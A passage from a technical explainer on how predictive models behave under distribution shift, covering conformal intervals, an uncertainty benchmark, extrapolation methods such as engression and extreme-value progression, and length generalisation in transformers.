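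All four checks use only inputs, so they can't detect a change in how outputs depend on inputs. If the same houses start selling for less, every new house may pass the checks even though every predicted price is too high. Detecting this change requires recent sale prices.

### Split conformal prediction

Many models can report error bars, and one might hope that these widen for unfamiliar inputs. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true value a stated share of the time, and the share measured on test data is its coverage. Split conformal prediction produces such intervals for any model. For 95% intervals, the procedure is as follows:

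1. Fit the model on part of the data and keep $n$ examples aside for calibration.
2. Compute the absolute error on each calibration example and sort the errors by size.
3. Let $q$ be the $k$-th smallest error, where $k$ is $0.95(n+1)$ rounded up.
4. For a new input, report the prediction plus or minus $q$.

With 99 calibration sales, $q$ is the 95th smallest error. The guarantee assumes that the new sale and the calibration sales are exchangeable, meaning that all orders of the 100 sales are equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than $q$. This holds even for an inaccurate model, but its intervals will be wide.

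The guarantee is for average coverage over all inputs. An agent's intervals could cover 99% of flats and 60% of farmhouses and still cover 95% of sales overall. If the agent then starts selling mainly farmhouses, the new sales are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, and overall coverage falls.

### Twelve kinds of error bar under shift

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, measured this loss of coverage for 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. They tested three degrees of shift. The first was an ordinary random split. In the soft shift, the training and test data overlapped, but the test data usually contained more cases from one end of a chosen variable, such as temperature. In the hard shift, the test data came from conditions with little or no representation in training:

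| Quantity predicted | Training data | Hard-shift test | Growth in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | cured up to 28 days | cured longer | 3.6 times |
| Heating need of buildings | up to 25% glazing | 40% glazing | 5.6 times |
| Power plant output | coolest 75% of hours | hottest 25% | 1.4 times |
| Yacht drag | lower speeds | higher speeds | 70 times |
| Wear of a ship's turbine | up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots | 14 times |
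| Remaining life of jet engines | compressor faults | compressor and fan faults | 1.4 times |
| Carbon monoxide in a street | before December | from December | 2 times |

Every method aimed for 95% coverage. The quantile methods predict the values below which 2.5% and 97.5% of outcomes should fall. The Bayesian and dropout networks each combine 100 random variants of one network, and the deep ensemble combines five separately trained networks. The conformal methods adjust another model's intervals using its calibration errors. These are the average results over the datasets, with coverage as a share of test points and width as a share of the target's full range:

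| Method | Coverage, random split | Coverage, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Dropout network | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Conformal quantile trees | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Quantile forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
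| Bayesian network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Split conformal, boosted trees | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Boosted quantile trees | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Quantile network | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| NGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Weighted conformal quantile trees | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88, where it answered | 0.36 |

On random splits, the intervals from the four conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of the test points in every dataset. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always give an interval had average coverage between 40% and 75%. Their coverage was lowest on the five datasets that required predictions beyond the training range of an input, where it averaged 46%, compared with 81% on the jet engine and street sensor datasets.

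The tree-based methods failed most completely, because trees repeat their last value and interval beyond the training range. In one run, two tree-based methods predicted an average heating need of 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre for buildings with 40% glazing, the value they had learned at 25% glazing. The true average was 25.4. Tree-based intervals contained the true value for 2% to 4% of these buildings and for none of the yacht tests. Conformal calibration could not correct this, because it used errors from cases where the trees had been accurate.

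Gaussian processes gave wider intervals far from the data, but these were not always useful. For the ship's turbine, the Gaussian process with its default kernel gave intervals that contained the true value in every hard-shift case, but they were twice as wide as the full range of the target. The deep ensemble's intervals were usually wider where its errors were larger, but they were still too narrow and contained the true value in 60% of cases.

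Tuning did not solve the problem. Lawal and colleagues tried several settings for each method on a held-out part of the training data. Improvements there were correlated with improvements on the random-split and soft-shift tests (rank correlations of 0.33 and 0.40), but hardly at all with improvements on the hard-shift tests (0.04). The tuned settings beat the defaults in 49% of the hard-shift cases. For the conformal Gaussian process, tuning lowered coverage from 1.00 to 0.54 on the ship's turbine and raised it from 0.25 to 0.72 on heating need.

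The weighted conformal method uses a classifier to estimate $w(x)$ and gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs. If the new input's own weight exceeds 5% of the total, the calibration cases cannot support a finite 95% interval, so the method abstains. Under hard shift, it abstained on 85% of points on average, and on 98% in the five datasets that required predictions beyond an input's range.

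Abstaining did not make the remaining answers reliable. On old concrete, the method answered only 3% of cases and covered 67% of those. Small samples also made it abstain unnecessarily. Even on a random split, it declined 31% of the yacht cases, because the calibration set was worth only about 19 equally weighted cases. Under soft shift, it abstained slightly more often with exact weights than with estimated ones, so poor estimates of $w(x)$ were not the main cause of the abstentions.

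The classifier misses changes in how the inputs relate to the outcome, as happened with the street sensor. For each feature, at most 1.6% of the winter readings were outside the earlier range, but the season and the ageing of the sensor had changed how the readings related to carbon monoxide. The weighted method still covered 95% of the cases it answered, though this coverage was not guaranteed. In a separate run, the ordinary Gaussian process covered only 69% to 74% of the hours in each month from December to March. Across all the datasets and methods, coverage fell most where prediction errors had grown most, so once some true outcomes are available, a rise in errors is a sign that the intervals may have failed too.

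### Ensembles that become more certain far from the data

The spread of an ensemble's predictions can even shrink as its errors grow. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the energy of carbon atoms in graphene, graphite and diamond. They built four ensembles of 100 models each, one by resampling the data, one by randomly switching off units, one by starting from different weights, and one by saving a single network at different stages of training. On held-out examples similar to the training data, the ensembles' spread was about as large as their errors.

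The researchers then had the ensembles predict the energy of crystals stretched or compressed well beyond the training examples. The spread grew at first, but more slowly than the error, and then levelled off or fell. For diamond, most of the correct energies were more than one standard deviation from the ensemble's average. In a simulation where nobody knows the correct energy, the small spread would wrongly suggest that the predictions were accurate.

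It is uncertain why the spread levelled off. The networks used an activation function that flattens at both ends, so their outputs might all stop responding to further changes in the input. But Kurniawan and colleagues found the same saturation near normal crystal spacings, where the predictions were good. The spread also levelled off in some tests of a different type of network. Switching off more units widened the error bars, but with 80% switched off, the network predicted nearly the same energy for every spacing.

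Random forests have a similar problem. In Meyer and Pebesma's European example, the spread of the trees' predictions did not match the pattern of true errors, while the dissimilarity index did.

### Building a test that exposes the problem

A random split would have hidden most of these failures. A better test holds out data that differ from the rest in the way future inputs will. An estate agent who expects to sell larger houses can train on the smaller ones and test on the largest fifth. A hospital group that plans to use a model at a new site can hold out each existing site in turn. A lender can train on earlier loans and test on later ones. Several tests of increasing difficulty, like those in the shipping study, show where a model starts to fail.

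As with the brain recordings, all measurements of the same person or machine must stay in the same split, including when calibrating error bars. For the jet engines, Lawal and colleagues compared calibration on whole unseen engines with calibration on random rows, which put readings from the same engine in both the training and calibration sets. Split conformal coverage on new engines was 0.96 with whole engines and 0.90 with random rows. In the worst-covered band of remaining life, it was 0.90 with whole engines and 0.78 with random rows. The random-row intervals were also about a quarter narrower, so they looked better even though they were less reliable.

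Holding out a later period helps only if that period contains the relevant change. The sensor data ran from March to the following April, so a test set from the last months before December would have contained no winter data. Lawal and colleagues tuned on random splits or, for the jet data, on random sets of whole engines, so their benchmark results don't show whether tuning on a held-out range would work better under hard shift.

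A test can also be too hard. If field samples are spread evenly over a map, holding out large blocks creates gaps much wider than any the model will be used to fill, so the measured error is too high. If the samples are clustered, a random split tests the model mostly near its training points, so the measured error is too low. Linnenbrink and colleagues cite a world map of soil worms for which $R^2$ was 0.46 with a random split and 0.19 with a spatial one.

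They recommend choosing the folds so that the distances from held-out points to training points resemble those from mapped places to training points. They tested this in 100 repeated simulations of Amazon forest mass with four sampling patterns. Matched folds gave reliable error estimates for three patterns, which ranged from evenly spread to clustered. In the fourth, the model had to predict for an entirely new region, and every form of cross-validation made it look more accurate than it was. The estimates came closer to the true error when the researchers counted only places inside the area of applicability.

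## Making a model predict beyond its data

### What the data leave open

Suppose a function $f$ fits every training example, all of which have $x$ at or below 10. Then $f(x) + c\cdot\max(0, x-10)$ fits them equally well for any number $c$, because the extra term is zero up to 10. At $x = 20$ that term is $10c$, which can be any number. Every prediction outside the training range therefore depends on an assumption that can't be checked against the training data.

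Even candidate functions that differ slightly inside the training range can be very hard to tell apart there. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compares $\sin(x)$ with a ninth-degree polynomial that approximates it around zero. The two typically differ by 0.0016 between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, but at $3\pi$ the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

Suppose the gap inside the range has a root mean square of $\varepsilon$, and the measurements have Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$. Aguilar and colleagues prove that no procedure using $n$ examples from the range can guarantee a better chance of picking the right candidate than

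$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With noise of 0.1, a 95% chance of choosing correctly between the sine and the polynomial takes at least 42,000 examples.

### Changing the inputs

Aguilar and colleagues trained models on $\sin(x)$ for $x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ and tested them between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. They then replaced the input $x$ with two columns, $\sin x$ and $\cos x$. Every $x$ beyond the range has the same values in these columns as some $x$ inside it, so the model no longer has to extrapolate. These are the average errors beyond the range, as a percentage of the average size of the true values:

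| Model | Input $x$ | Inputs $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 155.9% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model | 8.9% | 1.0% |

Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 100%. Inside the training range, the neural network's error was 0.3% with either input, so testing on a random split of the data would not have shown the difference.

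This test is easy because one of the new columns is the answer. A harder test used the target $\sin(x)\cos(2x)$, with the sines and cosines of $x$ and $2x$ as columns. The network had to learn how to combine them, and its error beyond the training range was 2.5%. Linear regression, which can't multiply columns, had an error of about 82%.

TimesFM did well even on the raw series because its pretraining biases it towards repeating patterns. This bias is also an assumption, and TimesFM still continued the training data as a wave when they came from the polynomial.

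Periodic columns require the right period. Aguilar and colleagues tested wrong ones on a function of two inputs that repeats every $2\pi$ in each. They trained networks on one full period and tested them on a later one:

| Assumed period | Error inside the range | Error one period later |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 11% too long | 0.004 | 0.258 |
| 9% too short | 0.071 | 0.298 |
| 20% too short | 0.206 | 0.575 |
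| None (raw inputs) | 0.012 | 0.554 |

Always predicting the average would give an error of 0.369. If the assumed period is too short, some inputs with different outputs get identical columns, and the error inside the range rises. If it is too long, no two inputs within a single period of data get identical columns, so the network can still fit the data well. Data covering several full cycles would expose both mistakes. The error also grows with distance. If the assumed period is 11% too long, the prediction is off by a tenth of a cycle after one true cycle and by half a cycle after five.

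Using correct periodic columns for only some of the inputs can be worse than leaving all of them raw. With four interacting inputs, using them for one, two or three inputs gave errors between 0.50 and 0.60, compared with 0.35 when all four were raw.

Taking logarithms, by contrast, straightens the relationship but leaves new inputs outside the training range. Under Kepler's third law, the logarithm of a planet's orbital period is a weighted sum of the logarithms of its distance from its star and the star's mass. Aguilar and colleagues fitted models to 1,881 planets that were less than half the Earth-Sun distance from their stars, and tested them on 481 planets farther out. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8%, compared with 60.9% for a neural network with the same inputs, which didn't continue the straight line. The regression's success is less impressive than it looks,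 because astronomers often use this law to calculate a planet's distance from its period.

The same idea applies to images. A network trained on tissue slides from three hospitals detected tumours at another hospital with an AUC of 0.754, because that hospital's stains had different colours. Converting all slides to a common stain raised the AUC to 0.984. A simpler method, standardising the colour channels of each image, worked about as well, with an AUC of 0.987.

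A model can sometimes predict beyond its training range by using a related measurement that is available where the target is not. In a simulated example in *Unveil the unseen* (2022), a random forest predicted a quantity beyond the training range of $x$ with an $R^2$ of 0.9995 when it also received a closely related measurement, and −1.75 when it didn't. This works only if the related measurement stays within its own training range and its relationship to the target still holds.

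### Changing the target

Suppose a firewood dealer sells $100 + 5t$ loads in quarter $t$, plus 10 in the first and fourth quarters of each year and minus 10 in the second and third. The highest figure in the first five years is 210 loads, in quarter 20. A plain random forest trained on those years can't predict more than that. The dealer will sell 230 loads in quarter 24, so the forest's prediction will be at least 20 too low. By quarter 44, it will be at least 120 too low.

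Now suppose the dealer first fits a straight line to the 20 quarters. In this example the seasonal pattern doesn't affect the slope, so least squares gives exactly $100 + 5t$. Subtracting the line leaves +10 in the cold quarters and −10 in the warm ones. These values stay in the same range every year, and a forest can learn them from the quarter's place in the year. For quarter 24, the line gives 220 and the forest adds 10, for a forecast of 230.

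The dealer could also predict the change from the same quarter a year earlier, which is always 20 loads. Predicting the ratio between those two quarters instead assumes growth by a constant percentage. The last yearly ratio for the fourth quarter is 210/190, or 1.105. Repeating it for five years gives 346 loads, but the true figure will be 310. Over the next year, the two predictions differ by only two loads.

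Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019), in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, turned the line-plus-forest method into a general procedure. Their linear part is a lasso, a regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. They had found that a plain forest's error in predicting Iowa's 2015 corn yields was slightly over 10% higher than linear regression's. Yields rise over the years as seeds and farming methods improve, and some years were hotter and drier than any in the training data. In simulations with inputs beyond the training range, the combined model did far better than a plain forest. When the true relationship was linear, the lasso alone did slightly better than the combined model.

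A very large lasso penalty removes the linear part and leaves only a plain forest. Zhang and colleagues chose the penalty by ordinary cross-validation, which mostly tests predictions inside the training range, where the linear part adds little. In their concrete-strength example, the combined model's average penalty was 1.0, compared with 0.08 for the lasso alone. An analyst who needs to extrapolate should choose the penalty using held-out data from the edge of the range.

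The simple part can also be a physical formula, with the model predicting only the formula's error. The formula then determines most of the prediction outside the training range, so the formula's errors carry over. In the shipping study, this may be why the models tied to the engineering formula did worse on the slowest and fastest ships.

### Linear models and Gaussian processes in tree leaves

A tree can extrapolate if each leaf contains a small model instead of an average. For the curve $y = x^2$ with data up to 10, a line fitted in a leaf from 8 to 10 gives 279 at $x = 20$, where the true value is 400. The leaf's average would give about 81. But the line's slope depends on few points. With ten random points in the leaf, noise in the data typically causes an error at $x = 20$ about six times as large as the noise.

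In *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026) put a Gaussian process in each leaf of a tree, partly because linear leaves tend to be overconfident. Near the centre of a leaf's training data, the tree predicts the leaf's average as usual. Farther out, the prediction shifts gradually to the Gaussian process's, and its error bars widen with distance.

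Their tree had a lower error than the same tree with constant leaves on 14 of 20 ordinary datasets. This comparison slightly favours their method, because they chose the kernel for each test fold by its error on that fold. They tested extrapolation only on simulated data from $y = 2x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3$, with training inputs between 0 and 1 and the most distant test inputs between 1.3 and 2. The true outputs there average 9.9, while constant leaves can't predict much above 6, so nearly any model that continues a trend would beat them. Very far from the data, a Gaussian process with a local kernel also returns to its prior mean.

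### Monotonic constraints

Many programs for boosted trees and neural networks let the user require that the prediction never falls as a given input rises. This prevents some absurd predictions but does little to improve extrapolation. For houses larger than any in the data, a boosted model that predicts the same price regardless of size satisfies the constraint, and so can a model that predicts €40 million.

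Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, ask how much two functions can differ at a distance $\delta$ outside the training range if they agree everywhere inside it. Straight lines can't differ at all, functions that never change faster than a rate $L$ can differ by at most $2L\delta$, and monotonic functions can differ by any amount.

Assuming both the direction of a relationship and its maximum rate of change gives useful bounds on predictions beyond the data. Suppose an estate agent believes that extra floor area never lowers a price and never adds more than €8,000 per square metre. A house 20 square metres larger than the largest in the data should then cost between €0 and €160,000 more than an otherwise identical house of that largest size. The review *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) describes a related method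 by Pfister and Bühlmann, which assumes that the curve's derivatives are no larger outside the range of the data than inside it. Such bounds fail if the relationship changes abruptly beyond the data.

### Physical laws and symmetries

A physics-informed neural network has a second term in its loss, which penalises outputs that violate a known differential equation. Suppose an engineer measures the temperature of a cooling tank for ten minutes. Under Newton's law of cooling, the tank's temperature falls at a rate proportional to its difference from the room's temperature. Checking this equation takes no measurements, so the engineer can apply the penalty at any time up to an hour, and the network is trained to follow the law even where it has no data. If the equation assumes a constant room temperature and someone opens a window, the predictions will be wrong. Aguilar and colleagues note that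 such networks help when the assumed equation is right and do worse when it is wrong.

A symmetry is a change to the input that leaves the output the same or alters it in a known way. For example, the force between two isolated particles depends on the distance between them, not on where the pair is. A model that receives only this distance will work just as well in a new location, unless something there, such as a charged wall, also affects the particles. Sine and cosine columns also use a symmetry, because their values stay the same when the input shifts by a full period.

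Biology has comparable regularities, such as the genetic code, which nearly all life shares and which groups DNA letters in threes. Aguilar and colleagues trained a small transformer on yeast DNA to recognise stretches that code for proteins, then tested it on five other organisms. With standard inputs, the AUC on the tuberculosis bacterium was about 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Adding features based on the genetic code raised it to 0.75. On the malaria parasite, the AUC was 0.96 with these features and at most 0.61 without them. The features also raised the AUC on yeast itself from 0.78 to 0.96, so part of the gain does not come from better extrapolation.

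### Symbolic regression

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data. One method, SINDy, selects a few terms from a list of candidates. Aguilar and colleagues ran it on the sine data, using either powers of $x$ or sines and cosines as candidates. Inside the training range, the error was 0.0% with both lists. Beyond it, the error was still 0.0% with sines and cosines but more than 9,999% with powers of $x$, because that list lacked the right terms.

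Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, propose choosing the formula that satisfies the simplest differential equation. The sine satisfies $y'' = -y$, while the ninth-degree polynomial's derivatives are all zero only from the tenth onwards, so the sine counts as simpler. They also prove that networks with sigmoid or tanh activations approach a constant far from the data, so these networks can't follow a wave or a rising trend indefinitely, as a formula can. This is one reason networks fail to extrapolate, but it doesn't show that the simplest formula is correct. When the data are noisy and cover a narrow range, several short formulas usually fit about equally well.

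### Engression

Suppose a farmer intends to spread fertiliser at doses of up to 100 kilograms per hectare, but the spreader is uneven and each plot gets up to 20 kilograms per hectare more or less than intended. Some plots meant to get 100 actually get 120, so their harvests contain information about a dose beyond the recorded range.

Shen and Meinshausen's method, engression, uses this information. It assumes that the output is

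$$Y = g(X+\eta),$$

where $X$ is the recorded input, $\eta$ is random noise independent of it, and $g$ is a curve that always rises or always falls. The usual assumption is $Y = g(X)+\eta$, with the noise added after the curve. If the farmer's spreader is exact and the scales at harvest are inaccurate, the spread of harvests at 100 kilograms contains no information about higher doses.

An ordinary regression predicts only an average or a median and ignores the spread. Engression trains a network to reproduce the whole distribution of outputs. The network takes the input and random numbers, so it returns a different output each time. For an example with true output $y$, training draws two outputs, $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$, and lowers the average of

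$$|y-\hat y| - \tfrac12\,|\hat y-\hat y'|.$$

The first term pulls the outputs towards the observed value, and the second pushes them apart. The average is lowest when the network's outputs have the same distribution as the real ones.

The method works beyond the training range for a distance roughly equal to the largest noise values. In simulations with training inputs up to 2 and noise of up to about 2, the predicted medians were nearly correct for inputs up to 4, then began to diverge from the true medians.

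Shen and Meinshausen also tested engression on 590 splits of real data, each with one input variable. They trained on the lower or upper part of the input's range and tested on the rest. The table shows how often each method's squared error was well above that of the best method on the same split, with the networks' settings chosen by cross-validation:

| Method | More than 10% above the best | More than double the best |
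|---|---|---|
| Engression | 28% | 3% |
| Network, absolute loss | 44% | 9% |
| Linear regression | 54% | 11% |
| Network, squared loss | 56% | 25% |
| Quantile forest | 83% | 28% |

Nearly every pair of variables appears in both directions, with each variable predicting the other. The noise assumption can't hold exactly in both directions, so the method seems to work even when the assumption is somewhat violated. The results don't show how well the method works with many inputs. Linear regression also did fairly well, which suggests that many of these relationships were close to linear beyond the training data.

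### Extrapolation with extreme-value theory

According to Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, models of insurance losses and fire risk under climate change often hold the prediction constant beyond the largest training input, or leave out such cases. Extreme-value theory offers an alternative. For most common distributions, values above a high threshold $u$ approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which has a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $\gamma$. If a value exceeds $u$ with probability $p_0$, the level that it exceeds with a smaller probability $p$ is roughly

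$$u+\frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\left[\left(\frac{p_0}{p}\right)^{\gamma}-1\right].$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 days had more than 30 millimetres of rain, and a fit to those 50 days gives $\sigma = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.2$. The predicted rainfall on the wettest day in 10,000 is then about 153 millimetres, compared with a typical 89 on the wettest day in 1,000. If $\gamma$ is close to 0, the prediction for 10,000 days falls to about 92 millimetres. An estimate of $\gamma$ from 50 days has a standard error of about 0.17, so the data hardly distinguish 0.2 from 0.

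Buriticá and Engelke's method, progression, extends this approach to predicting an output from an extreme input:

1. Transform the input and the output to the same scale, the Laplace distribution, using the formula above for the tails.
2. Inside the range, fit a forest. At the edge, fit the median output as $ax^* + b(x^*)^{\beta}$, where $x^*$ is the transformed input and $\beta$ is below 1.
3. Transform the prediction back to the original units.

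On the Laplace scale, a variable exceeds a positive value $x^*$ with probability $\tfrac12 e^{-x^*}$. A once-in-10,000-days rainfall therefore has a value of 8.5. If $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0$ for the flow of a nearby river, the median flow on that day has a value of 6.8, which the river exceeds about once in 1,820 days.

The method assumes that both variables have no upper limit, that their tails follow the Pareto approximation, and that the relationship becomes this simple near the edge. Under these conditions, Buriticá and Engelke prove that as the threshold moves into the tail, the relative error tends to zero over a range of inputs that extends beyond the data. With several inputs, they also assume that the effects are additive. In their simulations, progression beat random forests on shifted inputs. Progression would still fail if a dam overflowed at a rainfall higher than any in the data,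 because nothing in the earlier days would indicate the sudden change.

### Measuring at the edge or declining to answer

A few measurements beyond the range can be more useful than thousands inside it. At $x = 5$, the sine is −0.96 and the ninth-degree polynomial is 0.09. With noise of 0.1, one measurement there is almost certainly enough to identify the right function, while inside the range this takes 42,000 or more.

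Aguilar and colleagues compared two ways of choosing between four sets of input columns for the sine data. Using five-fold cross-validation inside the training range, they chose sines and cosines in 244 of 300 trials and one of two polynomials in the other 56. When they tested the candidates on a narrow strip just beyond the range, they chose sines and cosines every time. The strip must be wide enough for the candidates to differ noticeably, and testing on it can't reveal a change that begins farther out.

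New measurements may also be expensive, dangerous or, as with next year's prices, impossible. The model can then give no prediction and pass the case to a person or an established formula. This requires no assumption about how inputs relate to outputs outside the training range, but it needs a reliable check for unfamiliar inputs. It can also leave most cases without a prediction, as the weighted conformal method did under hard shift.

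The choice depends largely on how often such cases will arise. A city estate agent who is asked to price one farmhouse a year can send a surveyor, but an agent opening an office in the countryside needs records of farmhouse sales.

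## Language models on longer or more complex problems than they were trained on

### What counts as outside the training range

Users of a large language model usually can't check how closely a problem resembles the training text, because that text runs to trillions of tokens and most developers don't publish it. Even with the full text, it would be unclear whether to compare whole problems or the steps in solving them. For example, there are about $10^{40}$ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so nearly every multiplication of two such numbers is missing from any training text. But the text contains many shorter multiplications and many explanations of the method, so each step may be familiar even when the whole problem is new.

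*Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) calls a prompt "in-distribution" if a language model can reasonably respond to it. This usage is convenient for the paper's purpose, but it makes it true by definition that models succeed only in distribution.

Researchers can test generalisation more clearly by training small models on data they generate themselves, because they then know every training example. A common compromise is to fine-tune a pretrained model with a few billion parameters on an artificial task. The researchers then know which tasks they added, but the original training text may have included the individual steps.

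Experiments can test three kinds of novelty separately. Suppose a developer trains a model to follow lists of up to five instructions, such as reversing a word or replacing a letter. A list of nine instructions is a longer instance. A list with both reversing and replacing is a new combination of known steps if no training list contained both. An instruction to sort the letters alphabetically is a new step if no training list contained it.

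### Why longer problems fail

A transformer needs information about token order, and many models get it from numbers that encode each token's position or its distance from other tokens. If the training texts have at most 4,000 tokens, the model is never trained on tokens that are 5,000 positions apart.

In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 that had been trained only on texts of up to about 4,000 tokens. They hid a fact in a long text and asked the model for it. The model found the fact every time in texts of 4,000 tokens and never in texts of 8,000. The score at 8,000 stayed at zero even when the researchers let the layers that use position information look back only 4,000 tokens, so unfamiliar distances between tokens were not the only cause.

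Another cause is attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. It computes a score $a_j$ for each token and gives that token the weight

$$\frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_i e^{a_i}}.$$

Suppose the one relevant token has an attention score of 8 and all others have 0. Since $e^8$ is about 2,981, the relevant token gets 75% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, but only 3% in a text of 100,000. To keep 75% in the longer text, its score would have to rise by 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. Some developers therefore multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the length of the text.

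Errors also accumulate. If every step must be right and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the model solves a $T$-step problem with probability $p^T$. At 99% accuracy per step, it solves a 100-step problem about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it solves a 100-step problem about 90% of the time and a 1,000-step problem about 37% of the time. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore make a large difference on long problems. The actual success rate will be higher than $p^T$ if the model corrects some of its mistakes, and lower if later steps are harder than earlier ones.

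### How long the training examples must be

Training on more examples of the same length may not help a model solve longer problems. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of addition by Nogueira and colleagues, in which models trained on 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit numbers, whether they had 50 million or 3 billion parameters. Training on 30-digit numbers did carry over to 60-digit numbers. Beyond a certain amount of data, adding more made little difference.

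Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first formulas for how long examples must be to ensure that two transformers that agree on all of them also nearly agree on every longer input. Their proof replaces each long input with a short one for which each model gives almost the same output. For example, if a model's output depends only on the share of each letter, it gives the same output for a text with 600,000 *a*s and 400,000 *b*s as for one with three *a*s and two *b*s. For one-layer transformers, the required length grows with the size of the weights, the number of different tokens and the accuracy demanded. In one part of the formula, halving the tolerated error quadruples the length.

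Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no formula can calculate, for all transformers with two or more layers, how long a text must be to reveal any difference between two models. They start from a known theorem that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. For each equation, they construct a two-layer transformer that accepts a text only if the counts of certain letters solve the equation. If there is no solution, this transformer rejects every text, just like a model that always answers no. If someone could calculate the text length needed to reveal any difference between these two models, testing all texts up to that length would show whether any given equation has a solution, which the theorem rules out.

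The proof concerns transformers whose attention becomes more precise as the text gets longer. For transformers with fixed precision, which is what real computers use, the same researchers found that training texts of length exponential in the size of the model are always enough, and that in the worst case at least one text that long is necessary. Ordinary tasks may need much shorter texts.

### A few long examples can beat many short ones

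Suppose a model must learn to recognise whether a text contains every letter of a 15-letter alphabet. For texts of up to 14 letters the answer is always no, so a model that always answers no is right on all of them, however many it is trained on. If the letters are random, only about three in a million texts of 15 letters contain the whole alphabet, but 60% of texts of 50 letters do.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, proved a general version of this for transformers with fixed precision. With $N$ random training texts of length $K$ from an alphabet of $s$ letters, the error on longer texts is, with high probability, at most

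$$\frac{A}{N\cdot a(K)},$$

where $A$ depends mainly on the sizes of the trained model and of the smallest model that solves the task. The quantity $a(K)$ is the chance of at least $C$ successes in $K$ trials that each succeed with probability $1/s$, and $C$ is a threshold that grows with the complexity of the models. Below this threshold, $a(K)$ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

With two letters and a threshold of 10, $a(K)$ is 1/1,024 for texts of length 10 and 0.59 for texts of length 20, so doubling the length gives the same guarantee with about 1/600 as many texts. Doubling it again to 40 only raises $a(K)$ to almost 1, so it is then better to collect more texts than longer ones.

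The researchers tested this on three kinds of task, including the alphabet task. They trained ordinary transformers, kept those that fitted the training data perfectly, and tested them on texts five times as long. Longer training texts greatly reduced the number of texts needed, and more complex tasks needed more texts and longer ones. The size of the trained model mattered less than the theory suggests. The theory also can't yet give a usable number for a particular model, because its constants are too large, and it doesn't cover most ways of encoding positions. Still, it suggests checking whether the training examples are long enough to include the rare situations that long inputs will contain.

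### Longer training can make extrapolation worse

Training a language model for more steps on texts of the same length can make it worse at handling longer ones. Vasylenko and colleagues trained transformers with 400 million parameters on texts of about 2,000 tokens and tested them on texts of 4,000 to 8,000. With weight decay, a standard method that pulls the weights towards zero during training, the scores peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then fell. Without it, the peak was 55% higher and came at 44,000 steps, but scores had fallen to almost half of that peak by the end of training, at about 80,000 steps. The researchers describe this as overfitting to the training length, which a test on texts of 2,000 tokens would not detect.

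Dropout, which sets a random share of a layer's values to zero during training, reduced the problem. Most programs apply it before normalising the layer's values, which makes the average inputs to the next layer differ between training and use. Applying it after normalisation avoids this mismatch.

In another experiment, the researchers trained SmolLM3 on a further billion tokens, again in texts of about 4,000, with 30% dropout in the better position. The model then found the hidden fact every time, even in texts of 256,000 tokens. On RULER, a more varied set of long-text tests, the results were less impressive:

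| SmolLM3 version | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Dropout before normalisation | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after normalisation | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |

Dropout thus lowered the score by nine points at the training length. A corrected version that also keeps the spread of the values unchanged lowered it by only six and did slightly better on the longer texts. Multiplying the attention scores by a factor that depends on length helped further. In a related test, this raised the corrected version's score on texts of 256,000 tokens from 68 to 77.

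### Written-out steps

A language model can answer a problem directly or write out intermediate steps first, a method called chain-of-thought reasoning. Writing out the steps helps because a new, long problem can consist of short steps that the model has already learned.

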